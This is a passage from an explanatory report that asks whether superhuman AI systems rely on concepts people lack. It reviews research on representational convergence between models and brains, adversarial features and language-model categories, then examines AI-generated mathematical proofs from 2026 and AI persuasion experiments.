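- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks the pairs in each table and correlates the two rankings. The ranks of the six pairs differ by 1, 1, 3, 1, 1 and 3 places, which gives a correlation of 1 − 6 × 22 / (6 × 35), or 0.37.
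- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) first removes the row and column averages from each full table, including each picture's similarity of 1 with itself. It then multiplies matching entries, adds the products and scales the total so that identical tables score 1. It gives 0.92 here, because the large gap between animals and vehicles outweighs the smaller disagreements.

### Stronger models resemble one another

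According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks with different designs, goals and kinds of training data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. Huh and colleagues compare photographs and sentences to those shadows, and they expect larger networks to recover the same world from both. The idea is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but the paper also reports measurements.

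Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had representations more like one another's, while the representations of weak models varied. They then gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures a vision model represented as similar.

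However, the highest overlap was only 0.16. On average, fewer than two of the ten captions closest to a given caption belonged to the ten pictures closest to its picture. The score is far above the 0.01 expected from guessing but far below 1, a perfect match. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the shortfall from 1 is noise or a real difference.

They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised learner that finds out which observations tend to occur close together. Up to a constant, its similarity between two observations a and b ends up as

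K(a, b) = log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If dogs and leads appear together eight times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 8, whether the learner reads about them or looks at photographs. The proof assumes that each observation corresponds to exactly one event in the world, and each event to exactly one observation. Real captions break this assumption because they leave out most of what a photograph shows.

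Huh and colleagues also accept that AI researchers often try to make systems that work like people, so any convergence on human-like representations may reflect the researchers' choices. They accept too that systems built for one purpose might not converge, because shortcuts "detached from reality" may work better for them. This limits what the hypothesis can contribute here, since many of the clearest superhuman systems, such as chess engines and AlphaFold, have a single purpose.

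### How much of the convergence holds up

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons larger networks can look more alike than they are. If a network has many values per item and researchers test only a few items, the similarity measure CKA is well above zero even for unrelated networks. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A network with 30 layers and one with 40 have 1,200 pairs of layers, any of which could match by chance. Stronger models are usually both wider and deeper, so both effects tend to grow with performance.

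To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only the part of the real score above a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to one another, but not on the distances between them.

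Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted even the agreement about neighbours, because 1,024 pictures are so few. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other car, because nothing closer is available. Among millions of pictures, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same model of car. The overlap between vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models for the same kind of data still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in collections that large. When the number of neighbours grew with the collection, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

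Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. With rich captions, agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA. The dog and truck example shows the same pattern. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. Among the strongest, higher scores on reasoning and general knowledge benchmarks no longer went with greater similarity to vision models, although the old trend partly continued on two language benchmarks.

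You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, joined all the items in each representation using the set of links with the smallest total length, and found that stronger models agree more on which links belong to it. Agreement weakened as they also required the lengths of the links to match. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that this set always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and that such links made up about 88% of the shared ones. Comparing the links therefore mostly repeats the earlier measure of neighbour overlap.

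Shi and colleagues also question the correction for chance. When researchers pick the best of many layers, the score that shuffled data can reach differs from model to model, so subtracting it can remove a real trend. When Shi's team fixed the layers in advance, chance-corrected CKA still changed with model size in the same direction as before. They consider convergence on overall structure an open question, and attribute much of the dispute to differences in how strict the measures are.

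Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, found that untrained models had a CKA score of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Untrained networks with the same design presumably preserve much of the similarity already present in the text. Trained models also resembled each other most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, so two models can represent a question similarly without being any better at answering it.

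### Dimensions that networks share with the brain

None of these comparisons involves people. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) infers from the hypothesis that if networks and brains are both approaching the same representation of reality, larger and more broadly trained models should fit brain recordings better. Until a few years ago, image networks did fit brain recordings better as their performance improved.

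Some evidence suggests that the features networks share with each other are also the ones they share with the brain. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, split the activity of many image networks into more than 200,000 dimensions, each a separate pattern of variation across pictures. They measured how well other networks' activity could predict each dimension, and how well brain scans of eight people who had looked at 872 photographs of everyday scenes could predict it.

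Dimensions that other networks shared were also easier to predict from the brain scans. The correlation between how strongly a dimension was shared and how well it could be predicted from the scans was 0.61 for 20 networks that differed only in their random starting values, 0.65 for 19 networks of different designs and 0.68 for nine networks trained on different tasks. Part of this correlation arises because dimensions that account for more variation are easier to predict from anything. After Chen and Bonner corrected for this, the correlations fell to 0.29, 0.40 and 0.32. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but these resembled brain activity much less, so learning contributes to the match.

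Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions barely changed its similarity to the brain, but this may reflect the similarity measure more than vision. Gauthaman and Ménard (2024), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, found that people's brain responses to scenes share a very large number of dimensions, most too weak for the usual methods to detect. A measure dominated by the few strongest dimensions could miss a great deal that people share with one another but networks lack.

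Most of the dimensions Chen and Bonner found appeared in only one network and had no counterpart in the brain scans. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, used 22,248 photographs of objects to reduce each of 162 vision models to 50 dimensions. They showed volunteers the kinds of picture that scored high on a sample of 1,059 of these dimensions and asked what each dimension meant. The volunteers found no clear meaning in 4% of the most widely shared dimensions and 78% of the least shared.

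This could mean that networks contain many distinctions that people lack, or that much of what is peculiar to one network is noise. The peculiar dimensions mattered about as much as the shared ones for reproducing a model's own table of similarities, so they are not negligible. But how much a model shared with others was almost uncorrelated with its accuracy at recognising objects (−0.04 across 101 models). If either human-like or strange dimensions made a model good, we would expect some correlation, though an average over 50 dimensions could hide a few important ones.

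### Accuracy rises while the resemblance to people falls

Image classifiers provide the best evidence for the falling side of Olah's curve. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reviews three comparisons between networks and primates. All three measure accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Brain-Score, a public benchmark, tests how well a network's activity predicts the responses of neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. Among networks submitted to it, the fit improved with accuracy until networks classified about 70% of ImageNet correctly, at which point the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. The fit then declined as accuracy rose further.

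Because people can submit networks to Brain-Score without explaining how they trained them, Linsley and colleagues repeated the test with hundreds of models from a standard library. They used other recordings from the same brain area and compared the models' accuracy with that of five people who had spent a year labelling the photographs. 111 models performed at human level and four above it. The fit to the monkey recordings again began to fall as accuracy rose. One of the four superhuman models, released in 2023, fitted no better than a small network from 2019.

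The third comparison is with human behaviour, using maps from an online game called ClickMe in which people marked the parts of a photograph that show what the object is. In 2022, Thomas Fel and colleagues tested 84 networks and reported that more accurate classifiers matched such maps less well. In the review, the network that best matched the human maps had been trained to resist small misleading changes to its input. It captured about half of the variation in the maps, and more accurate networks did much worse. The network maps show how sensitive the answer is to each pixel. They are related to the saliency maps that Kim found unreliable, so this comparison is weaker than the two with neurons.

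Linsley and colleagues conclude that today's best classifiers use "entirely novel" visual strategies. Their examples are background textures, overall image statistics and watermarks, but people already have words for the first and last of these. Using watermarks helps a classifier only on photographs that have them. Some of the growing difference between networks and people could therefore come from clues that help on a particular collection of photographs without making the networks better at seeing.

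The results are also compatible with Chen and Bonner's. Chen and Bonner compared dimensions within networks, while Linsley and colleagues compared networks with each other. A classifier can keep the dimensions it shares with the brain while adding more and more that it doesn't share, which would lower its overall fit. Only four models exceeded human accuracy, so the data show much more about the approach to human level than about performance beyond it.

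In one of the few direct tests of whether human-like distinctions make a system less accurate, Fel and colleagues (2022) penalized networks during training for departing from the human maps. The networks then relied on more human-like parts of the image, and their accuracy improved, which is evidence that high accuracy doesn't require the unfamiliar strategies. Linsley and colleagues report that such networks also predict the monkey recordings better. But the penalty controls which parts of the image a network uses, not which features it extracts from them, so a network could rely on a dog's face, as a person does, and still use patterns in the fur that no person would notice.

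### Features that people cannot see

Such patterns exist and can help a classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the tiny changes behind adversarial examples contain useful patterns rather than only causing mistakes. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories, and changed each one imperceptibly until a trained network put it in a randomly chosen category. They then labelled the photograph with that category. To a person, almost all the pictures looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as ships and ships marked as frogs.

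A new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified about 63% of unaltered photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. The imperceptible changes must therefore have contained patterns that help identify ships or frogs in real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues called these patterns non-robust features because a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

These features meet part of this report's definition of a concept. They group situations together, they help with a task on new cases, and people can't see them. They are better candidates for unlearnable distinctions than the adversarial mistakes. Networks trained to resist small changes, and so to avoid these features, usually classify ordinary photographs less accurately than networks of the same design without that training. Some of the accuracy of ordinary classifiers therefore seems to come from distinctions that people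 don't draw. Consistent with this, the network that best matched the ClickMe maps had been trained to resist small changes.

Later work has weakened the case for calling these features concepts. Ang Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features were of little use to networks that learned in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of an image. Robust features, which survive small changes to the image, transferred much better. If a distinction helps only networks trained to label photographs, it looks more like a shortcut for that training than a new concept. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment also used tiny photographs, nearly all of which a person can classify, and nothing in it links invisible features to performance above human level.

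### Language models and human categories

Researchers can compare language models with human behaviour using data from 1970s psychology experiments, in which people sorted words into categories and rated how typical each one was. Most people, for example, think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Chen Shani and colleagues, 2025) compared these data, which cover 1,049 words in 34 categories, with groups formed from the representations of a range of language models.

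The models' groups of words matched the human categories much better than chance. But people's judgments of how typical a word was of its category were only weakly related to how close the word was to the category's name in a model's representation. Larger models did not match the human categories much better, and BERT, a Google model from 2018, matched them better than some much larger and more capable models. In this test, models did not move steadily toward human categories or clearly away from them as they improved.

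Shani and colleagues also scored each set of categories on how briefly it summarises the words and how much detail it loses. The models' groups were more economical than the human ones. Lomasov and colleagues cite this as a parallel to their chess network, where human concepts faded with depth. The comparison favours the models, though, because the score measures lost detail as distance within a model's own representation, and the method that formed the groups keeps that distance small. People also use categories to reason and communicate, which the score doesn't measure, so their less economical categories may serve more purposes.

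### The test that is missing

These studies measure how much of a system's representation people share, but not whether the unshared part explains why the system outperforms them. A network could have thousands of unfamiliar dimensions and still outperform people because it has sharper versions of a few familiar ones, or it could be 95% human-like and outperform them because of the remaining 5%.

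Researchers could test where a superhuman system's advantage comes from by deleting the dimensions of its representations that neither human judgements nor brain recordings predict, then measuring how much of its lead over people remained. As a control, they would delete an equal amount of variation from the shared dimensions. They would have to retrain the system after each deletion, since a network that suddenly loses any part of its activity may fail for reasons unrelated to concepts. If the system fell to human level only when it lost the unfamiliar dimensions, its advantage would depend on distinctions that people lack. If it kept most of its lead without them, familiar distinctions would be enough.

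Published studies have done parts of this. Mahner and colleagues measured what the peculiar dimensions contribute to a model's table of similarities, but not to its accuracy. Chen and Bonner reduced networks to their shared dimensions and tested how well they still matched the brain, but didn't test how well they recognised objects. Fel and colleagues measured accuracy after changing what networks relied on, but they made that change only by steering the networks toward the right parts of the picture.

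Image classification is also a poor place to look for large superhuman gains. People are already good at it, and they supply the labels that define a correct answer, so a system that drew a better distinction than the labellers could be marked wrong. A stronger test would measure performance by an outcome that doesn't depend on human opinion, such as a patient's later health or the result of a chess game.

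## Whether the strongest results of language models used new ideas

In 2026, language models began to solve mathematical problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. A proof is right or wrong regardless of anyone's opinion. It also shows its steps, so specialists can compare them with the existing literature and judge whether the model succeeded through search, breadth, weighting, recombination or a new distinction. Nobody has finished that comparison for most of these proofs, but nine mathematicians have made it for one.

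### Points one unit apart

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. He had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking a large grid so that a longer distance shared by many pairs became the unit. Before the shrinking, a point has 4 neighbours at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

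He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs eventually falls below n^(1+δ) as n grows. The model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n.

OpenAI says the model is general-purpose and was not trained specifically for mathematics. OpenAI found the proof while testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the argument, and each of the nine mathematicians added a personal assessment.

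### How the counterexample works

Mathematicians can treat the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers, called the Gaussian integers, have their own prime factors. The ordinary prime 5, for example, splits into (2 + i) × (2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies exactly one unit from zero. In a grid with spacing 1/5, adding this number to any point gives another grid point one unit away.

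Each further prime that splits this way multiplies the number of such unit steps, but it also requires a finer grid and so more points. Each new prime is larger than the last, so each multiplication requires a larger increase in points, and Erdős's arrangements do only slightly better than a plain grid.

The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. In larger systems called number fields, a single ordinary prime can split into hundreds or thousands of factors. The simplified proof uses the prime 101 and fields of ever higher degree, in which 101 splits into ever more factors. The factors come in pairs, like 2 + i and 2 − i, and the number of ways to combine them grows exponentially with the number of pairs. A counting argument shows that enough of these combinations yield numbers of length 1. Each number in the field corresponds to many points in the plane, one for each pair.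 The proof keeps the numbers whose points all lie within a fixed distance of zero, then places each number in the plane using one of its points.

Suppose, for illustration, that each further pair multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of unit steps from a typical point by 2. Ten more pairs then give 10^30 times as many points and about a thousand times as many steps. The number of steps therefore grows as the tenth root of n, the number of points, and the arrangement has about n^1.1 unit pairs however large it gets. The real gain is much smaller. The exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10^−38 in the simplified proof, and Will Sawin, one of the nine, has since raised the excess to 0.014.

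The amount required per pair stays fixed only if the number fields do not become too complicated as their degree rises. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s that there are infinite towers of number fields that meet this condition.

### What was known and what was new

| Ingredient | Where it had appeared before |
|---|---|
| Treating grid points as numbers in a number field | A standard way to read Erdős's own construction |
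| The counting argument that produces numbers of length 1 | Ellenberg and Venkatesh used a similar one to study factorisation in number fields |
| Endless towers of fields that stay simple | Golod and Shafarevich; later researchers used them for error-correcting codes and sphere packing |
| Towers in which chosen primes split completely | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna proved more than the model needed |
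| Raising the degree without limit to place points in the plane | New in this problem |

Alon and colleagues say the new part of the proof is two lemmas that join these ingredients. The lemmas use only standard terms and introduce no new kind of mathematical object. Victor Wang, another of the nine, notes that the complete argument takes a few pages to explain to a reader with about a year of graduate number theory. The proof thus combines existing ideas in an ingenious way.

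The nine differ on how much credit the recombination deserves. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, calls it a natural but highly non-trivial extension of the old grid. Finding it required someone to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect other number fields to be useful, and know the relevant theory. Few people met all four conditions, and he attributes the model's success to patience and a broad command of technique. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent reading the model's, but they had no particular reason to try.

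Arul Shankar gives the model more credit. He calls the proof very "human" and reads it as evidence that such systems can have original ideas and carry them through. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample himself using fields of limited degree, and had avoided letting the degree grow because such arguments are hard to control and often fail. He warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. Sawin explains that a good mathematician might have stopped early because the method gives exactly Erdős's bound in any fixed field, so nothing suggests that changing the field will help.

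### Counting the hints

Gowers proposes a measure of a proof's difficulty that closely resembles description length. It starts from the shortest string of bits that would let experts reconstruct the proof. An expert without help could try all 2^k strings of length k, so Gowers suggests a score such as 2^k + t, where t is the time experts need once they have the hints. He would also count a surprising hint as more bits than its length. The hint "look for a counterexample" takes one bit, since the alternative is "look for a proof", but it gives about 6.6 bits of information to a mathematician who thinks the conjecture has only a 1% chance of being false.

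For the unit distance proof, that would be the first hint. The second would be to go back to the standard grid and generalise it. Sawin suggested another, to try number fields of increasing degree with primes of limited size, though he doubted that it would make the rest routine. The whole sequence seems fairly short to Gowers, because most of the ideas were already in print. He suspects that experts would have needed many more hints to reach Guth and Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, which brought unexpected tools into the field. He admits that this is speculation and that he lacks the background to judge the number theory in detail.

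His measure fits the definition used here well. A proof that runs to hundreds of pages may still need few hints, in which case it contains little that experts could not supply from concepts they already know. The measure also shows why the disproof is a favourable case for the model. Gowers first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and was relieved to learn it was a disproof, because a proof seemed to need a major new idea, while he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things. But he still bet that AI would soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than they had looked.

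### Hundreds of results at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of results. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 groups (21%). Most of the rest prove or disprove general statements, so the tendency toward counterexamples that reassured Gowers in May does not hold for these results.

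Search alone explains these results less well than one might expect. OpenAI said that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive public service. Leech and colleagues estimated very roughly that this amounts to 1 to 20 million tokens, or word fragments. A person would need between a week and six months of full-time work to read that much text, and mathematicians often spend longer on one problem. If the proofs hold up, the model must have judged well which combinations to pursue, either because it draws distinctions that people don't or because it knows more of the literature than any person does.

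The success rate tempers this. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems, so it published results on about 9% of them. Leech and colleagues note that it claims to have fully solved only 63% of those. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The failures would also help here, because if the unsolved problems were mostly ones that experts expect to need new theory, that would be evidence that the model mainly recombines existing ideas.

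Many of the manuscripts remain unverified. About 42% of the results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. But in the days after the release, Leech and colleagues found that nobody had confirmed that the Lean versions state the original problems correctly. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Sutherland expects most of the batch to be correct or repairable.

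Readers also struggle with the writing. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Bad exposition could explain this as well as unfamiliar ideas could. Experts rewrote the unit distance proof in a few pages, and rewriting the October papers in the same way would show which of them can also be shortened.

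A result can also have a long description without containing a new concept. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a manuscript claiming that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. Aubrey de Grey's 2018 proof that four colours are not enough used a set of 1,581 points. Such a set may have no short definition, but it is one object that settles one question. It would become a concept only if mathematicians could recognise other sets of the same kind and use them to answer other questions.

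### Ten thousand agents and a million lines of code

Search contributed far more to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI says it can. In its solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up. The terms in the equations grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth and the energy finite.

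About 10,000 copies of the model worked together on this problem and reached the answer 88 hours after the first agents started. They produced about 130 billion tokens, which would take one person more than 3,000 years to read full-time. OpenAI's staff also steered them by asking some groups for a proof and others for a disproof. Asking for a disproof gave those groups Gowers's first hint. The staff also passed the best insights from one group to another.

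The outline uses only ideas that any student of fluids would recognise. The difficulty is the exact cancellation, which mathematicians are still working through. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of the proof does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Until specialists have understood the proof, nobody can say whether it contains a new idea or, if it does, who had it first.

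OpenAI's next Millennium Prize claim rests more visibly on earlier work. In October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of three of the four fundamental forces, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. This would solve one part of the prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof extends techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the AI contributed labour, using concepts that already existed.

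A committee of five physicists accepted the result in November after checking that about a million lines of Lean code state the right problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, the mathematician Peter Woit disputes that the work solves half of the prize problem and sees few new ideas in it. Lean can certify an argument that nobody has understood, so a result may be beyond doubt even if nobody has examined its ideas.

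In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on long-standing open problems. Experts who reviewed the work told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Wood had raised the same complaint about the unit distance proof. She points out that people who fail to cite a close precedent have usually not read it, but a language model has probably seen it in training. A missing citation is therefore poor evidence that the model had the idea independently.

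The best candidate for a new concept is a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers in any number of dimensions, but it is also among the least examined. On November 23, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant, which says that some polynomials are easy to define but impossible to compute efficiently by addition and multiplication. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that several recent results in this area, including claims about the fastest way to multiply matrices, share this framework, and presents this as a sign that AI is creating general tools.

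A framework that solves several problems is reusable, while the unit distance construction has not yet been shown to be reusable. But tensor geometry is an established field, and experts may find that the framework extends it in a way they can state in a paragraph. Three independent programs have checked Anthropic's Lean proof. At the time of the report, no mathematician had published a full check.

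### Persuasion at human speed

Persuasion allows a more direct test, because researchers can take away one advantage and see what remains. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

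The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted people's views more than the debaters did. In the next experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The researchers also added a slowed version of the AI, limited to a debater's typical message length and writing time.

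| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Gap to unrestricted AI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

When the AI's speed and length were limited, it tied with the coached debaters and lost its whole measurable lead over them. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect and the number of accurate claims for 75%, so the number of claims seems to matter more than their accuracy.

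This is the report's clearest case of superhuman performance from speed and breadth. The AI had instructions to persuade by giving information, a strategy every debater knows. Coaching showed the debaters exactly what the AI did but did not significantly improve their performance, because a person could not type 294 words in a second. Pasting in prepared text might have closed some of the gap, but the researchers had disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages.

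The slowed AI still wrote more than the coached debaters, about 350 words to their 280, because its conversations lasted 6.4 exchanges on average against their 4.7. The researchers did not repeat the slowing test in their fourth experiment, where an AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, measured against people who had an unrelated chat. The AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, when the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

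### Adding numbers on a clock

A model may also reach ordinary answers by a method that no person uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models add whole numbers below 100 by representing each number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles. One circle repeats every 10 numbers, so 7, 17 and 27 share a position on it, and others repeat every 2, 5 and 100 numbers.

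To add two numbers on a circle, one adds their angles. On the circle of 10, each step is 36 degrees, so to add 27 and 58, one adds 252 and 288 degrees. The sum is 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle of 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, and the angles 97.2 and 208.8 add up to 306, the position of 85. A network may read that angle only as somewhere near 85, but the smaller circles determine the last digit.

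When the researchers replaced the models' internal values with values calculated from the fitted circles, the models kept much of their ability to add. The researchers were less certain how the models combine the two angles. One possible way is the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which is taught in school trigonometry.

People don't add this way, but the method uses only familiar concepts. Angles, remainders and last digits are school mathematics, and a reader could learn the procedure from the paragraph about 27 + 58. A system restricted to human concepts could therefore still use it. A probe for "carry the one" might find nothing in these models, but researchers found a short explanation by looking for repeating patterns.

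The models in the study were not superhuman at arithmetic. Their method is relevant here only as a clear example of an unusual procedure that can be described in ordinary terms. The unit distance proof is similar, since experts knew each step but were surprised by the order.

### Does human text confine a model to human concepts?

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word of text that people wrote. One might object that they therefore inherit human concepts, and that their proofs would look familiar even if a stronger system of another kind would need new ones. The unit distance proof fits this objection. Wang thinks that the model's written reasoning probably shows it using Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's papers. If the objection is right, the successes of language models are little evidence about AlphaZero or whatever comes after it.

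Language models do start from human text, but that text constrains them less than the objection implies. Books teach addition by carrying, yet the three models learned to add with circles, because training rewards predicting the right next word regardless of the internal method. Text also records things that its authors did not understand. For example, a model predicts the next entry in a table of tide heights better if it has a better theory of tides than the clerk who copied the table. Learners can also add to the concepts they inherit, as mathematicians do when they learn from textbooks and then define new concepts.

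Reinforcement learning weakens the objection further. A model attempts a problem many times, and training makes whatever it did in successful attempts more likely. If a computer checks the answer, as it can with a Lean proof, a successful attempt need not resemble anything a person would write. AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which came partly from training on its own games, is an earlier example.

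Such training can reinforce only what the model tries. Suppose a strange approach comes up once in 10,000 attempts. In ten attempts at a problem, the model has about a 0.1% chance of trying it. In 100,000 attempts, the model will try it about ten times, and training will make it more common if it works. Cheap computing and automatic checking therefore make the model more likely to depart from human habits. When people grade the answers instead, they tend to reward what they recognise, so training pulls the model back towards their concepts.

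How far this has gone in today's models is hard to tell. The reasoning behind the unit distance proof is in readable English, with lines such as "Number fields deserve a closer look." Shankar could follow how the model tried many ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the important one. Gowers cautions that much of the thinking might lie behind each written step, as the circles lay behind the models' sums. OpenAI also released only an abridged version of the reasoning for the unit distance proof and, for the October batch, summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.
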